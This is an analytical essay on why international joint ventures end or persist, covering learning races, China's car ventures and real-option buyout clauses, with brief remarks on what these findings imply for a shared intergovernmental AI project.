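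Different comparison groups may explain part of this disagreement. Acquired firms behaved more like joint ventures in Li's data, so a study that combines acquired and newly built subsidiaries would find a smaller gap. Location may matter too, since Li's study and the one by Hennart and colleagues covered only the United States. Either way, the large sample makes it hard to argue that joint ventures are generally much more fragile than other foreign businesses.

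Rivalry between partners seems to damage joint ventures more than differences in national culture do. In Park and Russo's study of electronics ventures, a venture was significantly more likely to fail when its partners competed with each other outside it. *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation* (Park and Ungson, 1997) followed 186 joint ventures and found that cultural distance in general had no effect on whether the partners dissolved them. Ventures between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms.

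Survival also varies with the size of the parent's stake. Dhanaraj and Beamish (2004), in *Effect of equity ownership on the survival of international joint ventures*, examined 12,984 overseas subsidiaries of Japanese companies and found that the larger the parent's share, the less likely the subsidiary was to end, although the relationship was not linear. Subsidiaries in which the parent held more than 80% ended about as often as wholly owned ones. Dhanaraj and Beamish therefore object to the common practice of treating every stake between 5% and 95% as a joint venture, since a sample full of 90% stakes will look much more stable than one full of small stakes. However, companies may take large stakes in the projects they trust most, in which case the stake would partly be a sign of good prospects rather than the cause of survival.

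Control seems to help survival most when a venture's assets have little value elsewhere. *Equity Control and the Survival of International Joint Ventures* (2005) covers Japanese ventures in 12 Asian countries from 1985 to 1996. High foreign ownership could improve survival when the assets were highly specific to the venture. A parent that cannot easily move or sell its equipment has more reason to want the final say over it.

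The ownership split, however, appears to influence buyouts more than closures. Mata and Portugal, in *The Termination of International Joint Ventures*, found that a venture's size and the specificity of its assets affected the likelihood of closure but not of acquisition. The original equity split was among the factors related to a full takeover by one partner. Kogut found a similar contrast among his 92 ventures. Buyouts were more common in industries with few competitors and after unexpected growth, whereas dissolution depended largely on whether the partners had other business agreements between them.

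If different kinds of ending have different causes, counting them together can hide the effect of each cause. Konara, Stone and Mohr, in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, argue that when the business environment becomes less risky, a company is more likely to buy out its venture and less likely to divest it. Suppose this raised buyouts from 10 to 15 in every 100 ventures and lowered divestments from 15 to 10. The total would stay at 25, and a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that risk made no difference.

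### Change and survival can both mislead

In *International Joint Venture Instability*, Yan and Zeng (1999) argued that earlier researchers had defined and measured instability inconsistently and left its relationship with performance unclear. Those researchers had also concentrated on ventures' outcomes instead of how the ventures developed, and their results were of little use to managers. Yan and Zeng proposed a neutral definition in which instability is a process with many parts and may be good or bad.

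*International Joint Venture Instability*, a doctoral thesis (Cheng, 2013), describes instability as a process in which the partners might renegotiate the contract, redistribute control, give the venture a new strategy or change how they deal with each other. Such changes can help a venture adapt, and a venture that never changes may be failing to respond to its surroundings.

Cheng also sees a practical drawback in recording all these changes, because it requires observing each venture for a long time, which limits the number of cases. A neutral definition that treats all adaptation as instability will also count nearly every venture as unstable at some point, so a high rate would be very weak evidence that the partners were in trouble.

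Yan and Zeng are right, though, that survival is a poor measure of success. In 1993, Paul Beamish reviewed 12 studies of joint ventures in China. According to the summary in Ivey Business School's *Joint Ventures and Alliances Article and Book Chapter Abstracts* (2021), the ventures were generally stable, but their foreign partners were not very satisfied with the results. Many of the ventures also had a fixed term, so they would eventually be counted as endings even if everything went to plan. Reuer found in *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance* that ending a venture sometimes raised the parent company's value, and that continuing could be costly.

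Changing the terms is not always a healthy adaptation, however. *The Trap of Continual Ownership Change in International Equity Joint Ventures* describes partners who respond to early disappointment by repeatedly rearranging ownership and control, which can lock the venture into bad choices and start a downward spiral. A series of renegotiations may therefore be a warning sign, even though a single one may repair a partnership.

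Whether an ending is a failure also depends on whose position one considers. Cheng notes that parent companies may be content to close a venture early because they have got what they wanted. For the venture itself, which has its own managers and staff, an early closure is still instability.

None of this explains why many joint ventures last so long. *Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (Yan, 1998) argues that we need to consider the forces that hold a venture together as well as those that pull it apart. To explain what holds ventures together, Yan draws on structural inertia, the idea from organisation theory that established organisations tend to keep their form because changing it is expensive and disrupts arrangements people rely on. Changing a joint venture's terms also normally requires the consent of partners who may disagree about every alternative,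 so a contract can stay in place after the balance of power between them has shifted.

In the earlier example of A and B, who shared a project worth 100, A could demand 70 instead of 50 once its outside option rose to 60. Now suppose that A loses 25 to delay and lost work whenever it tries to change the arrangement, including by leaving. A would end up with 45 after renegotiating and 35 after leaving, so it does better to accept the old 50. If its outside option later reaches 75, A can demand 77.5, which leaves it 52.5 after the loss, more than the old 50. B's share then falls from 50 to 22.5 in one step. Inertia can thus keep a deal unchanged for years while one partner's outside option improves, and the eventual change may be large and sudden.

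### What carries over to governments

The samples consist of commercial ventures, so applying these findings to a shared AI project between governments is an inference. The methods carry over more easily than the rates. Anyone measuring the stability of such projects would have to decide whether one country's withdrawal counts as an ending if the others continue. They would also need to compare these projects with national and corporate AI projects, which can run out of money or lose their leaders' support without any quarrel between partners. A newly begun project would be an unfinished observation for many years.

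Commercial break-up rates are a poor guide to how often governments' joint projects would end. Many of these rates count buyouts, which may leave both companies better off. A company can usually put a price on its share of a factory, but a government that joined an AI project for its security might not want to sell at any price, and its partners might forbid it to sell to an outsider. Governments also care about jobs and prestige, which could keep a project going after a company would have closed it.

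Beamish's review of joint ventures in China also mentions that many planned ventures never went ahead, so survival data may miss many cases where a wary partner stayed out.

Some of the causes more plausibly apply to governments than the rates do. States that compete outside an AI project might find it harder to keep the project together, as competing electronics firms did. Kogut's finding about other business agreements suggests that close allies might have an advantage, because falling out over AI would put their trade and defence ties at risk.

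The evidence on larger groups is mixed. Beamish and Kachra (2004) examined 1,335 Japanese ventures with three or more partners and found no significant relationship between the number of partners and performance. But Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, argue that having more partners makes stakes last longer if all the partners are competitors, and shortens them otherwise. So it is hard to say whether a project with seven member countries would be safer with four.

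Unequal size may matter less than one would expect. In a 2005 study of 145 Japanese joint ventures, Beamish and Jung found no significant relationship between the difference in the parents' size and the venture's survival. This is mildly encouraging for plans like Belfield's, in which the United States would be far stronger than its allies from the beginning. But the sample is small, and partners can allow for a stable inequality when they agree on terms. Inkpen and Beamish explain instability by shifts in bargaining power after the venture has begun, especially when one partner acquires the knowledge it needed from the other.

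## What happens when one partner learns what the other knows?

Companies usually form an international joint venture because each has something the other lacks. A foreign manufacturer might bring technology and a brand, while its local partner knows the customers, the suppliers and the officials who issue permits. Inkpen and Beamish argue that once one partner has learned enough to stop depending on the other, its bargaining power rises and the original bargain becomes obsolete. That partner can then ask for more ownership or control. If the other refuses, the partner that learned can offer to buy the whole venture, or it can leave and carry on alone. Inkpen and Beamish concentrate on foreign partners that learn about the local market, but a local partner can also learn from the foreign one.

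Learning can also weaken a venture without shifting power between the partners. In the earlier example, A and B's project was worth 100, and each could get 20 alone. If both learn enough that each could get 45 alone, they still split the 100 equally, but the gain from staying together shrinks from 60 to 10. A modest setback or a good outside offer could then end the project.

### What makes learning fast or slow

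In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) examined nine alliances in detail to find out what determines how much partners learn from each other. An alliance is any lasting cooperation between companies, including a joint venture. He concluded that some partners are better at learning than others, and that unequal learning changes their relative bargaining power. He also doubted that a long, stable alliance is necessarily successful, since a company may be content to stay while its partner absorbs its most valuable skills. The study can show how this process works, but nine cases are too few to establish how common it is.

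A company learns faster if it intends to. One that joins a venture to learn will send its best engineers and ask them to report back, while one that only wants to share costs may never ask what its staff have learned. *Learning and Knowledge Acquisition through International Strategic Alliances* observes that few firms manage this process systematically, so many companies probably learn less than they could.

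Partners can also have different intentions. Nielsen (2002), in *Why do international joint ventures fail?*, argues that ventures break down when one partner wants to make better use of skills that both already have and the other wants to develop new ones. He offers this as a set of theoretical propositions for others to test.

Learning also requires access to the other partner's work and the ability to understand it. Access matters most for tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down. Nielsen notes that researchers consider jointly owned companies better than looser agreements at passing on this kind of knowledge, because staff work side by side for years and can copy whole routines. The ability to understand what the other side is doing, which researchers call absorptive capacity, requires some earlier experience in the field.

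General Motors learned slowly from Toyota despite having plenty of access to its methods. The two companies ran a joint car plant in California, NUMMI, from 1984 to 2010. GM's executives tried to spread Toyota's production system to their other American plants and largely failed, even after more than two decades, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023).

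A partner can also stay ahead by continuing to innovate. Suppose a learner starts 60 points behind in skill and gains 15 points a year. If the teacher doesn't improve, the learner catches up in four years. If the teacher improves by 10 points a year, the gap closes by only 5 points a year and catching up takes twelve years. If the teacher improves by 15, the learner never catches up and the bargain need not become obsolete. Kobrin found the same protection for manufacturers whose technology kept changing. It lasts only as long as the teacher keeps improving in skills that the learner still needs.

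### Why a partner may stay after it has learned

Partners are in a *learning race* when both want to learn and each suspects that the other will leave once it has finished learning. Each tries to absorb the other's skills first so that it needs the other less. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* contrasts trying to win this race with being a good partner. A company that opens its laboratories helps the venture but may hasten its partner's departure, while keeping them closed protects the company but limits what the two can achieve together.

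Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explain when partners are most likely to compete in this way. They distinguish private benefits from common benefits. *The Scope of Alliances* defines private benefits as those that go to only some of the partners, and common benefits as those that go to all of them collectively. If a carmaker learns to build better gearboxes in a joint venture and puts them in its own cars, it gains a private benefit. The profit from the cars that the venture itself sells is a common benefit. Competition is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones.

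Suppose each partner contributes 4 a year and receives a common benefit of 10. A partner that has learned everything it wanted still gains 6 a year, so it stays. If the common benefit is only 3, the partner would lose 1 a year by staying, so it leaves as soon as it has finished learning.

In the second case, the companies joined only for the private benefits. Each gains 20 once it has mastered the other's skills, and nothing before then. A fast learner that needs three years pays 3 in total, collects 20 and leaves. Its partner, which needed six years, has also paid 3 but gained nothing. If it had foreseen this, it would have hurried, hidden its own skills or stayed out. If there is also a common benefit of 10, the fast learner still collects its 20 after three years, but it has a reason to stay, which gives the slow learner time to finish.

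This comparison leaves out the learner's outside option. If the learner could make 7 a year after costs by running the same business alone, a gain of 6 would no longer keep it in the venture. The other partner could still keep it by giving up slightly more than 1 of its own 6. The learner's falling dependence would then lead to new terms instead of a break-up, as in Inkpen and Beamish's theory.

The size of the private benefit depends partly on how much business a company does outside the alliance, which Khanna and colleagues account for with a measure called relative scope. A conglomerate that learns about batteries in a small car venture might use the knowledge in ten other industries, while a company that makes only those cars has nowhere else to use it. Kapmeier (2005), in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, builds a simulation model on the same distinction between common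 and private benefits and likens private benefits to a hidden agenda.

*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that these simple economic models leave the framework somewhat disconnected from how companies manage alliances. This seems fair, since a manager rarely knows when the company has finished learning or what the lessons are worth.

The idea that partners always race also depends on the model's assumptions. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2021) built a model that includes the need to encourage effective collaboration. Partners still race in some cases, but in others they help the other learn by making their own operations easier to understand, or even by reducing their own ability to absorb knowledge. Reducing that ability could make sense if the other side would otherwise hold back its best work.

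### Do partners learn and then leave?

*Joint venture instability, learning and the relative bargaining power* (Nakamura, 2005) provides some of the clearest evidence that learning changes the terms of a joint venture. It uses data on joint ventures in Japan after the Second World War, where foreign companies' bargaining power came from their superior technology, marketing and management. Companies with more of these strengths could enter with a larger share of a venture, or without a partner at all. As the Japanese partners learned from their ventures and their industries did more of their own research, the partners' bargaining power grew, which could erode the foreign companies' ownership.

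Nakamura's estimates support this account, although the learner here was the local partner. Inkpen and Beamish concentrate on cases where the foreign partner learns. However, the Japanese partners could also draw on better Japanese research, which would have weakened a foreign company's position even if it had taught its partner nothing.

By the 1990s, some American writers feared that Japanese companies were using joint ventures in the United States as a "Trojan horse" to take the local partner's skills and then abandon it. The finding that Japanese parents gave up stakes in American joint ventures more often than they gave up wholly owned subsidiaries does not confirm this fear, because it does not show whether the parents had learned anything before they left or had planned to leave.

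Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, tested the Trojan horse hypothesis directly by assembling a full data set of Japanese companies with joint ventures in the United States and following the ventures over time. The Japanese partners did not behave as the hypothesis predicts. The full data set matters because a few bitter break-ups can become famous while dozens of uneventful partnerships go unnoticed.

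A related study by Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002) compared the later growth of Japanese companies that first entered America with a local partner and those that entered alone. If joint ventures had given Japanese investors a special opportunity to extract American know-how, the companies with partners might have grown faster. The researchers found no difference. This is weaker evidence, because companies that knew little about America may have been more likely to choose a partner. They would then have started behind, and matching the others' growth could be a sign that they had learned something.

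*Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe* (2010) describes an alternative to the Trojan horse view, which it calls cooperative specialisation. Each company continues to do what it does best, and the venture is stable because neither wants to take over the other's work. Such a venture has large common benefits and small private ones, so it would fit Khanna and colleagues' framework just as well as a race does.

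Partners also renegotiate for reasons that have little to do with learning. Reuer and Ariño (2000), in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, surveyed Spanish companies and analysed 80 of their alliances. Contract changes were more likely when a company had changed its strategy in a way that affected the alliance, and when the original contract had weaker safeguards. International alliances were no more or less likely to change their contracts than domestic ones. The survey did not measure how much the partners had learned, so it cannot rule out Inkpen and Beamish's explanation. However, a new contract alone is poor evidence that one partner has learned faster than the other.

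### How China made learning a condition of entry

China's government planned for its car industry to learn from foreign partners. In 1978 the country produced only 2,600 passenger vehicles. That October, a delegation from General Motors suggested joint ventures to Chinese officials. The foreign company would contribute know-how and product lines as its share of the capital, while the Chinese side would provide factories and workers. American Motors formed the first car venture with a Beijing company in 1983, and Volkswagen formed the second in Shanghai a year later.

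At first, the Chinese partners learned little. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024) explain in a later version of their paper that foreign carmakers wanted to avoid a tariff of around 250%, and that the ventures mostly assembled kits of imported parts. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required the ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%. The Chinese partners were all state-owned, so the government also had considerable influence over the ventures' main decisions.

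Foreign companies often regarded this exchange of technology for market access as coercion. But economists have argued that a joint venture also reduces the risk of hold-up. One plausible reason is that a government that imposed worse terms on the venture would hurt its own company too.

The Chinese partners eventually used their experience to compete. In 2006, SAIC, the Shanghai company that worked with Volkswagen and General Motors, launched its own Roewe brand, and First Auto Works (FAW) launched Besturn. Surveys by the research firm J.D. Power, which Bai and colleagues used, show how quickly quality improved. The figures below are the number of problems owners reported per 100 new cars.

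| Maker | 2003 | 2014 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 278 | 94 | 66% |
| Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner | 508 | 123 | 76% |
| Chinese carmakers without one | 349 | 134 | 62% |

Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner began with by far the worst cars but overtook the others. The joint ventures may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The companies with foreign partners were all state-owned, for example, while many of the others were private. Those with partners also had more obvious faults to fix.

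Bai and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific sign of learning. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW made fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese partners were learning from their ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's should have been relatively fuel-efficient. The industry as a whole roughly fit this pattern. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese companies' models. The resemblance grew gradually, as one would expect if learning took time.

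The published version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2025), attributes a modest 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' cars from 2001 to 2014 to the ownership tie. This figure excludes what all Chinese carmakers learned from having foreign companies in the country, so it understates how much foreign know-how contributed to the whole industry.

Much of the knowledge seems to have spread through workers and suppliers. Engineers moved from the ventures to Chinese companies, and suppliers that had learned to meet a foreign carmaker's standards also sold to Chinese carmakers. Workers who changed jobs also spread knowledge to companies outside the ventures, though the Chinese partners benefited more. Only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the industry came from a joint venture, so limits on patent licences would probably have done little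 to stop this learning. This suggests that such limits may also do little to stop engineers from taking knowledge home from a shared AI project.

The ownership cap also makes it hard to infer bargaining power from the partners' shares. China lifted the cap in 2022, and BMW agreed to pay Brilliance $4.1 billion to raise its stake in their venture from 50% to 75%. If Brilliance had learned enough to do without BMW, one might have expected Brilliance's share to grow instead. The law had probably kept BMW's stake below what it could have negotiated.

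### When the teachers became customers

Foreign carmakers' skills then lost much of their value as the market shifted to electric cars. Their advantage lay in engines, gearboxes and the designs built around them, but electric cars depend more on batteries, software and driver assistance, which Chinese companies could develop faster and more cheaply. Gasgoo's *Auto Joint Ventures in China Seek a New Way Forward* (2026) reports that joint-venture brands had 60–70% of the Chinese market less than a decade ago and about 30% in 2025. Many of these brands' factories have closed.

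Volkswagen began to buy technology from the Chinese car industry it had helped to teach. In 2023 it invested $700 million in XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, for a 4.99% stake. Caixin's *Volkswagen Turns to Xpeng Chips and Driving Tech for Next-Gen China Models* (2025) describes a further agreement to put XPeng's chips and driver-assistance system into new Volkswagens for China. In March 2026 the two companies started mass production of their first jointly developed car, according to Caixin's *Volkswagen, XPeng Start Mass Production of First Joint EV for China* (2026).

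Learning from a joint-venture partner explains only part of this reversal. XPeng was not one of the state-owned companies that had spent decades working with foreign carmakers. BYD and Geely, two of the Chinese companies now expanding in Europe, had no foreign partner in Bai and colleagues' data. In terms of the earlier example, the 60-point gap in the old skills mattered less because other companies changed which skills counted, not just because the learner caught up. Inkpen and Beamish's chain still applies from that point on, since dependence had fallen and bargaining power had shifted, but the cause lay largely outside the partnerships.

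Even so, several of the old ventures have survived. On 5 August 2026, SAIC and General Motors extended theirs by 20 years, to 2047. They signed a year early, and the venture remains an equal partnership, according to China Daily's *GM, SAIC extend joint venture agreement to 2047* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times, *Foreign automakers’ market share shrinks in China* (2026), also lists extensions of Honda's venture with GAC until 2038 and Volkswagen's with SAIC until 2040. Because these ventures lasted, they are a poor guide to how the rest fared.

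General Motors and SAIC kept their equal shares but changed what the venture does. Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM* (2026) explains that their engineering centre in Shanghai used to adapt GM's global designs for China and now develops original ones. The venture has made a profit for seven consecutive quarters, after a loss in early 2024. GM's sales in China had collapsed over the previous decade. Chen's *SAIC, GM extend joint venture by 20 years* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that GM will stop selling Chevrolets there. It will instead export Buicks and Cadillacs from China to the Middle East, Africa, South America and elsewhere.

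Khanna and colleagues' framework can explain why the venture continues even though the Chinese side has much less left to learn. The venture still earns money for both parents, which can give a partner reason to stay after it no longer needs to learn. GM, formerly the teacher, now needs Chinese engineering and suppliers more than it did, and may have something to learn from its partner.

Similar partnerships are now appearing in Europe, where the Chinese company usually brings the technology. In October 2026, Stellantis, the owner of Opel, Peugeot and Fiat, started building a car in Zaragoza, Spain, that its Chinese partner Leapmotor had designed. Xinhua's *China, Europe drive deeper automotive cooperation* (2026) notes that the factory had been running at about half capacity and that Leapmotor needed a European base. On 20 November, Opel signed an agreement to develop a new car with Leapmotor.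 Gasgoo's *European Automakers Begin Paying for Chinese Car-Making Technology* (2026) says the European side is spending €100 million on the project. Ford and Geely plan to share Ford's factory in Valencia through a venture owned 66% by Ford and 34% by Geely.

Observers disagree about who will gain from these deals. *Stellantis' contrarian China bet* (Axios, 2026) quotes Michael Dunne, a consultant on the Chinese car industry, who calls Stellantis's strategy a surrender by a company that can no longer compete. In *Europe's bet on Chinese EV joint ventures may be solving yesterday's problem* (Xu, 2026), industry veteran Soh Weiming expects Chinese carmakers to set up factories across Europe without sharing their technological secrets, in which case European companies that intend to learn from their partners would lack the access to do so.

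The Chinese companies want to understand European customers and earn their trust, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Carmakers Forge Partnerships in European Factories* (2026). This is the kind of local knowledge that Inkpen and Beamish had in mind. A Chinese carmaker that acquires it may no longer need a European partner, and BYD was already preparing in July 2026 to open its own factory in Hungary.

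## Are some joint ventures meant to end in a buyout?

Partners in a joint venture learn skills from each other and find out whether the business is any good. A company that builds a factory alone in an unfamiliar market spends all the money before it knows whether anyone will buy the product. If it takes half of a joint venture, it risks half as much. It can watch sales for a few years and then try to buy its partner's share, keep its half or leave. It may have hoped for a buyout from the start, although many failure rates include buyouts as endings.

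Researchers call this kind of opportunity a *real option*. An option is a right, but not a duty, to do something later at a known cost. It is "real" when it concerns a business, a factory or a laboratory rather than a financial asset such as shares. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, contrast this view with the older one of joint ventures as marriages, which were considered good if they were long and harmonious.

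### What is the right to buy worth?

Suppose a venture will be worth either 200 or 60, with equal chances. A firm owns half of it and may buy the other half for 60 once the result is clear. In the good case the other half is worth 100, so the firm buys it and gains 40. In the bad case it is worth 30, so the firm doesn't buy. With an even chance of gaining 40, the option to buy is worth 20, before any discount for the wait.

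The right to buy is valuable because the firm can refuse. If it had to buy in both cases, it would gain 40 or lose 30, for an average gain of 5. Being able to refuse is worth more when the venture's future value is less certain. In the last column of the table, the venture will be worth either 240 or 20, which has the same average as before but a wider spread.

| | Worth 200 or 60 | Worth 240 or 20 |
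|---|---|---|
| Average value of the venture | 130 | 130 |
| Average gain from a duty to buy the other half for 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Average gain from a right to buy the other half for 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Average gain from a right to sell one's own half for 60 | 15 | 25 |

The firm gains more by buying the half it does not own if the venture's good outcome gets better, and it loses nothing on that half if the bad outcome gets worse. The right to sell works the opposite way, because the firm uses it only when the venture does badly.

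*Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning* (Chi and McGuire, 1996) uses a model of this kind to work out how large a stake each partner would want. A firm that has only a right to buy prefers a small initial stake. At the same price per share, a firm with a quarter of the venture could buy the other three quarters for 90. They would be worth 150 in the good case, so the right would be worth 30 instead of 20, and the firm would have less money at risk in the bad case. A firm that has only a right to sell prefers a large stake, because it can make its partner buy all of it at the agreed price.

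### Who pays for it?

The firm gains at its partner's expense. In the good case, the partner sells a half worth 100 for 60, so it loses the 40 that the firm gains. A partner that foresees this will ask for at least 20 at the start. Chi and McGuire show that whenever the partners will agree afterwards on what the venture is worth, a right to buy or sell moves money between them without increasing their combined wealth.

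Often the partners fix no price in advance and negotiate one at the time of the buyout. If both can see that the half being sold is worth 100, its owner will not take less, so the buyer gains nothing and its freedom to buy has no value.

Both partners can gain from a buyout only if they may come to value the venture differently. In another version of Chi and McGuire's model, each partner's valuation is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other's. With the figures above, there is a 50% chance that the venture is worth 200 to one partner and 60 to the other. The partner with the lower valuation then owns a half worth 30 to itself and 100 to the other partner. If it sells that half for 65, each partner gains 35. At the outset, the prospect of this sale is therefore worth 17.5 to each partner, or 27.5 if the possible values are 240 and 20. So two companies might reasonably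 form a venture partly because one of them will probably buy the other out, even though they don't know which.

One partner may value the venture more because it fits better with the rest of its business, or because it has learned more. Li, James and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options*, note that unequal learning looks better here than in a learning race, because the partner that learned faster can earn more from the venture's assets and so can afford to pay the slower one a good price for them. This assumes that the faster learner cannot just take what it knows and leave. Li and colleagues also cite Chi and Seth's (2004) warning that partners who expect a large transfer of wealth may waste resources competing for power beforehand.

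In the power-generation venture between the engineering companies Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and Westinghouse, ABB had the right to buy the venture and Westinghouse had the right to sell. Kogut, writing in Chief Executive, thought this was probably a gradual exit by Westinghouse, which either was still reluctant to leave or was staying until ABB could run the American business alone.

### Do partners buy when the news is good?

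In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Kogut tested the option theory on his 92 American manufacturing ventures. If companies treat their ventures as options to expand, they should buy out their partners when the market grows unexpectedly. The link between unexpected growth and buyouts mentioned earlier fits this prediction. Unexpected shortfalls in shipments, by contrast, did not make partners any more or less likely to dissolve a venture.

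This difference matters because, if surprises simply unsettled partnerships, bad ones should have ended ventures too. A company with an option does not have to act on bad news, and it may do better to wait. Suppose a partner can close a disappointing venture today and recover 30. Waiting a year costs 5 and gives a one-in-four chance that its share will be worth 80. If the market does not recover, the partner can still get its 30. Waiting is worth 37.5 on average after its cost, so it makes sense to keep a venture that looks like a failure.

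Kogut regarded the asymmetry as strong support for the theory. The theory does predict it, but 92 ventures is a small sample for showing that something has no effect. Managers might also keep poor ventures open because they do not want to admit a mistake. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Bragger and colleagues (1998) in which people ran a simulated marketing project. Those who received more variable feedback took longer to give up and invested more often. They could have been waiting sensibly or been reluctant to accept failure, and Kogut's data allow the same two explanations.

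Later research on biotechnology also supports the theory. Folta and Miller (2002), in *Real options in equity partnerships*, examined when companies buy more shares in their research partners. According to Li and colleagues' summary, companies bought more when the partner's field had greater growth potential and when uncertainty about it was lower. A company that already knows a technology is valuable has less reason to wait. Further purchases were generally less likely when the partner had more shareholders, but this effect weakened when uncertainty was high. One explanation is that waiting is risky when somebody else might buy first.

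Newer evidence from China covers more ventures. Konara and colleagues followed 459 ventures founded between 1985 and 2010. By the end of 2014, the foreign parent had bought out or divested 110 of them. They looked at falls in political, economic and financial risk, and at the risk that comes with having more partners. Both affected buyouts more than divestments, an asymmetry similar to the one Kogut found.

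*What Makes and What Does Not Make a Real Option* examines how large a share companies took in 6,472 ventures between Chinese and foreign companies. Its results suggest that option reasoning applies to uncertainty that partners can only wait out, such as the state of the economy, but not to uncertainty they can assess and act on immediately. This limit is in tension with Chi and McGuire's argument that doubts about a partner's honesty or effort also make a venture more valuable as an option, because a company can watch how its partner behaves before revealing much of its technology.

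### Why do so few contracts name a price?

Very few joint ventures include a buyout right like the one in the example. *Real Options in International Joint Ventures* (Reuer and Tong, 2005) looked at ventures between American companies and partners from 36 countries. Li and colleagues report that only about 1% had an explicit option to buy, and that this share hardly changed from year to year. Most of the evidence on buyouts therefore concerns companies that had a chance to buy but no contractual right to do so at a set price.

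The exceptions fit the theory fairly well. Explicit rights to buy were more common where the American company owned less than half, as expected if such a right is worth most to a partner with a small stake. They were also more common in a company's main line of business, and less common in countries with strong protection for intellectual property. Chi and McGuire had predicted the effect of intellectual property protection. Where the law protects technology poorly, a foreign company would want to start with a small transfer and have the right to buy its partner out later.

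But the rights were also rarer in countries with more political risk, even though uncertainty is supposed to make options more valuable. Perhaps companies doubted that the host country would let them use the right.

*The assignment of call option rights between partners in international joint ventures* reports that the right to buy out the other partner more often went to the one whose business complemented the venture better and which had more experience of joint ventures. Companies also seemed to treat this right and a larger initial stake as substitutes. Chi (2000), *Option to acquire or divest a joint venture*, models both prices set at the start and prices negotiated later, and implies that the right should go to the partner less certain of the venture's value. Experienced partners are not obviously the less certain ones, so this part of the theory remains doubtful.

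Li and colleagues cite Seth and Chi (2005) for several reasons why these clauses are rare. At the start, the partners may not know which of them will want to buy, and they will know much more about a fair price later. A bad price can also damage the venture. In the example, suppose the partner that granted the right to buy could raise the good outcome from 200 to 240 by working harder. It would still receive only 60 for its half, so it has no reason to do so. A right to sell at a high price has a similar effect on the partner that holds it, because that partner will be paid well even if it lets the business decline.

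Leaving the price open can also discourage effort. In a theoretical analysis of shareholder agreements, Chemla explains rights to buy and sell as a way to keep partners investing when a later renegotiation might change their shares, which is the hold-up problem again. Partners therefore have to choose between fixing a price that may turn out to be wrong and negotiating one later, when the stronger side may take advantage.

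The right to buy can also help when one partner is selling know-how. The buyer cannot judge the knowledge before receiving it, or easily check whether the seller is teaching it properly. Chi and McGuire suggest that the seller should keep a large share at first and receive the purchase price only after the buyer has seen that the transfer worked. They admit that the buyer might learn everything and then leave, or insist on a lower price. This danger is greater with knowledge than with machinery, because both sides can use knowledge at once. This suggests that the danger would be serious in a shared AI project, whose weights can be copied.

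### Do managers use these options well?

All of this assumes that managers notice their options, value them roughly correctly and act at the right time. Trigeorgis and Reuer discuss Adner and Levinthal's (2004) objection that the theory applies to fewer decisions than its supporters think. An option on shares has a price and an expiry date, but a manager whose firm owns half of a joint venture may have neither, and has to guess what the venture is worth from incomplete information. Without an expiry date, the manager can always argue for waiting another year.

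The results for companies as a whole are mixed. Reuer and Leiblein (2000) expected companies with more international joint ventures to suffer less from returns below their target, since they could limit their losses. According to Li and colleagues, Reuer and Leiblein found no such benefit. The companies may have failed to use their flexibility, or may have formed the ventures for some other reason. But Tong, Reuer and Peng found that ventures in which a company held a minority stake, and those outside its usual business, raised the value investors placed on its future growth. Investors seem to believe that some of these options have value, whether or not managers use them well.

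Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, found that companies gained significant value when they sold ventures to concentrate on their other businesses. Companies that bought ventures in order to grow did not show a similar gain. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a buyer who paid full value would not be expected to gain, and investors might already have allowed for the purchase. Li and colleagues add that, in Kumar's data, ending a venture created less value when its industry was more uncertain, which is the expected result if the company was giving up a chance to wait.

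### When success ends the partnership

For the weaker partner, the uncomfortable implication is that good news can end the venture. It may have joined to share in a success, only to find that success is what makes the stronger partner want the whole business. How much it then receives depends largely on what the two agreed at the start. Let A be the stronger partner and B the weaker one, each with half of the venture that will be worth 200 or 60:

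| Terms agreed at the start | B's result in the good case | B's result in the bad case | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may buy B's half at an independent valuation | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| A may buy B's half for 60 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| A may buy B's half for 60, and pays B 20 for this right | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| A may buy B's half for 60, and B may sell it to A for 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Under the second set of terms, B bears the loss if the venture fails and A takes most of the gain if it succeeds. The payment of 20 compensates B for this on average. If A's right to buy and B's right to sell have the same price, B has in effect sold its half on the first day and will be paid later. If ABB and Westinghouse chose equal prices, Westinghouse was in this position, which would fit Kogut's view that it was leaving.

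With no agreed terms, B could do worse than in any row where it gets at least 60 for a successful venture. Suppose the venture succeeds and A has learned enough to threaten to leave. If B's half would be worth only 50 without A, B will accept 51 for it, even though it is worth 100 while they stay together. A's right to buy for 60 does not protect B, because A can choose not to use it. B needs its own right to sell for 60, or another rule for setting the price, such as a buy-sell clause. Even then, A must be able to pay, and B must be able to force it to pay, which is harder if A is a government.

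## Can partners bind each other with hostages and matching investments?

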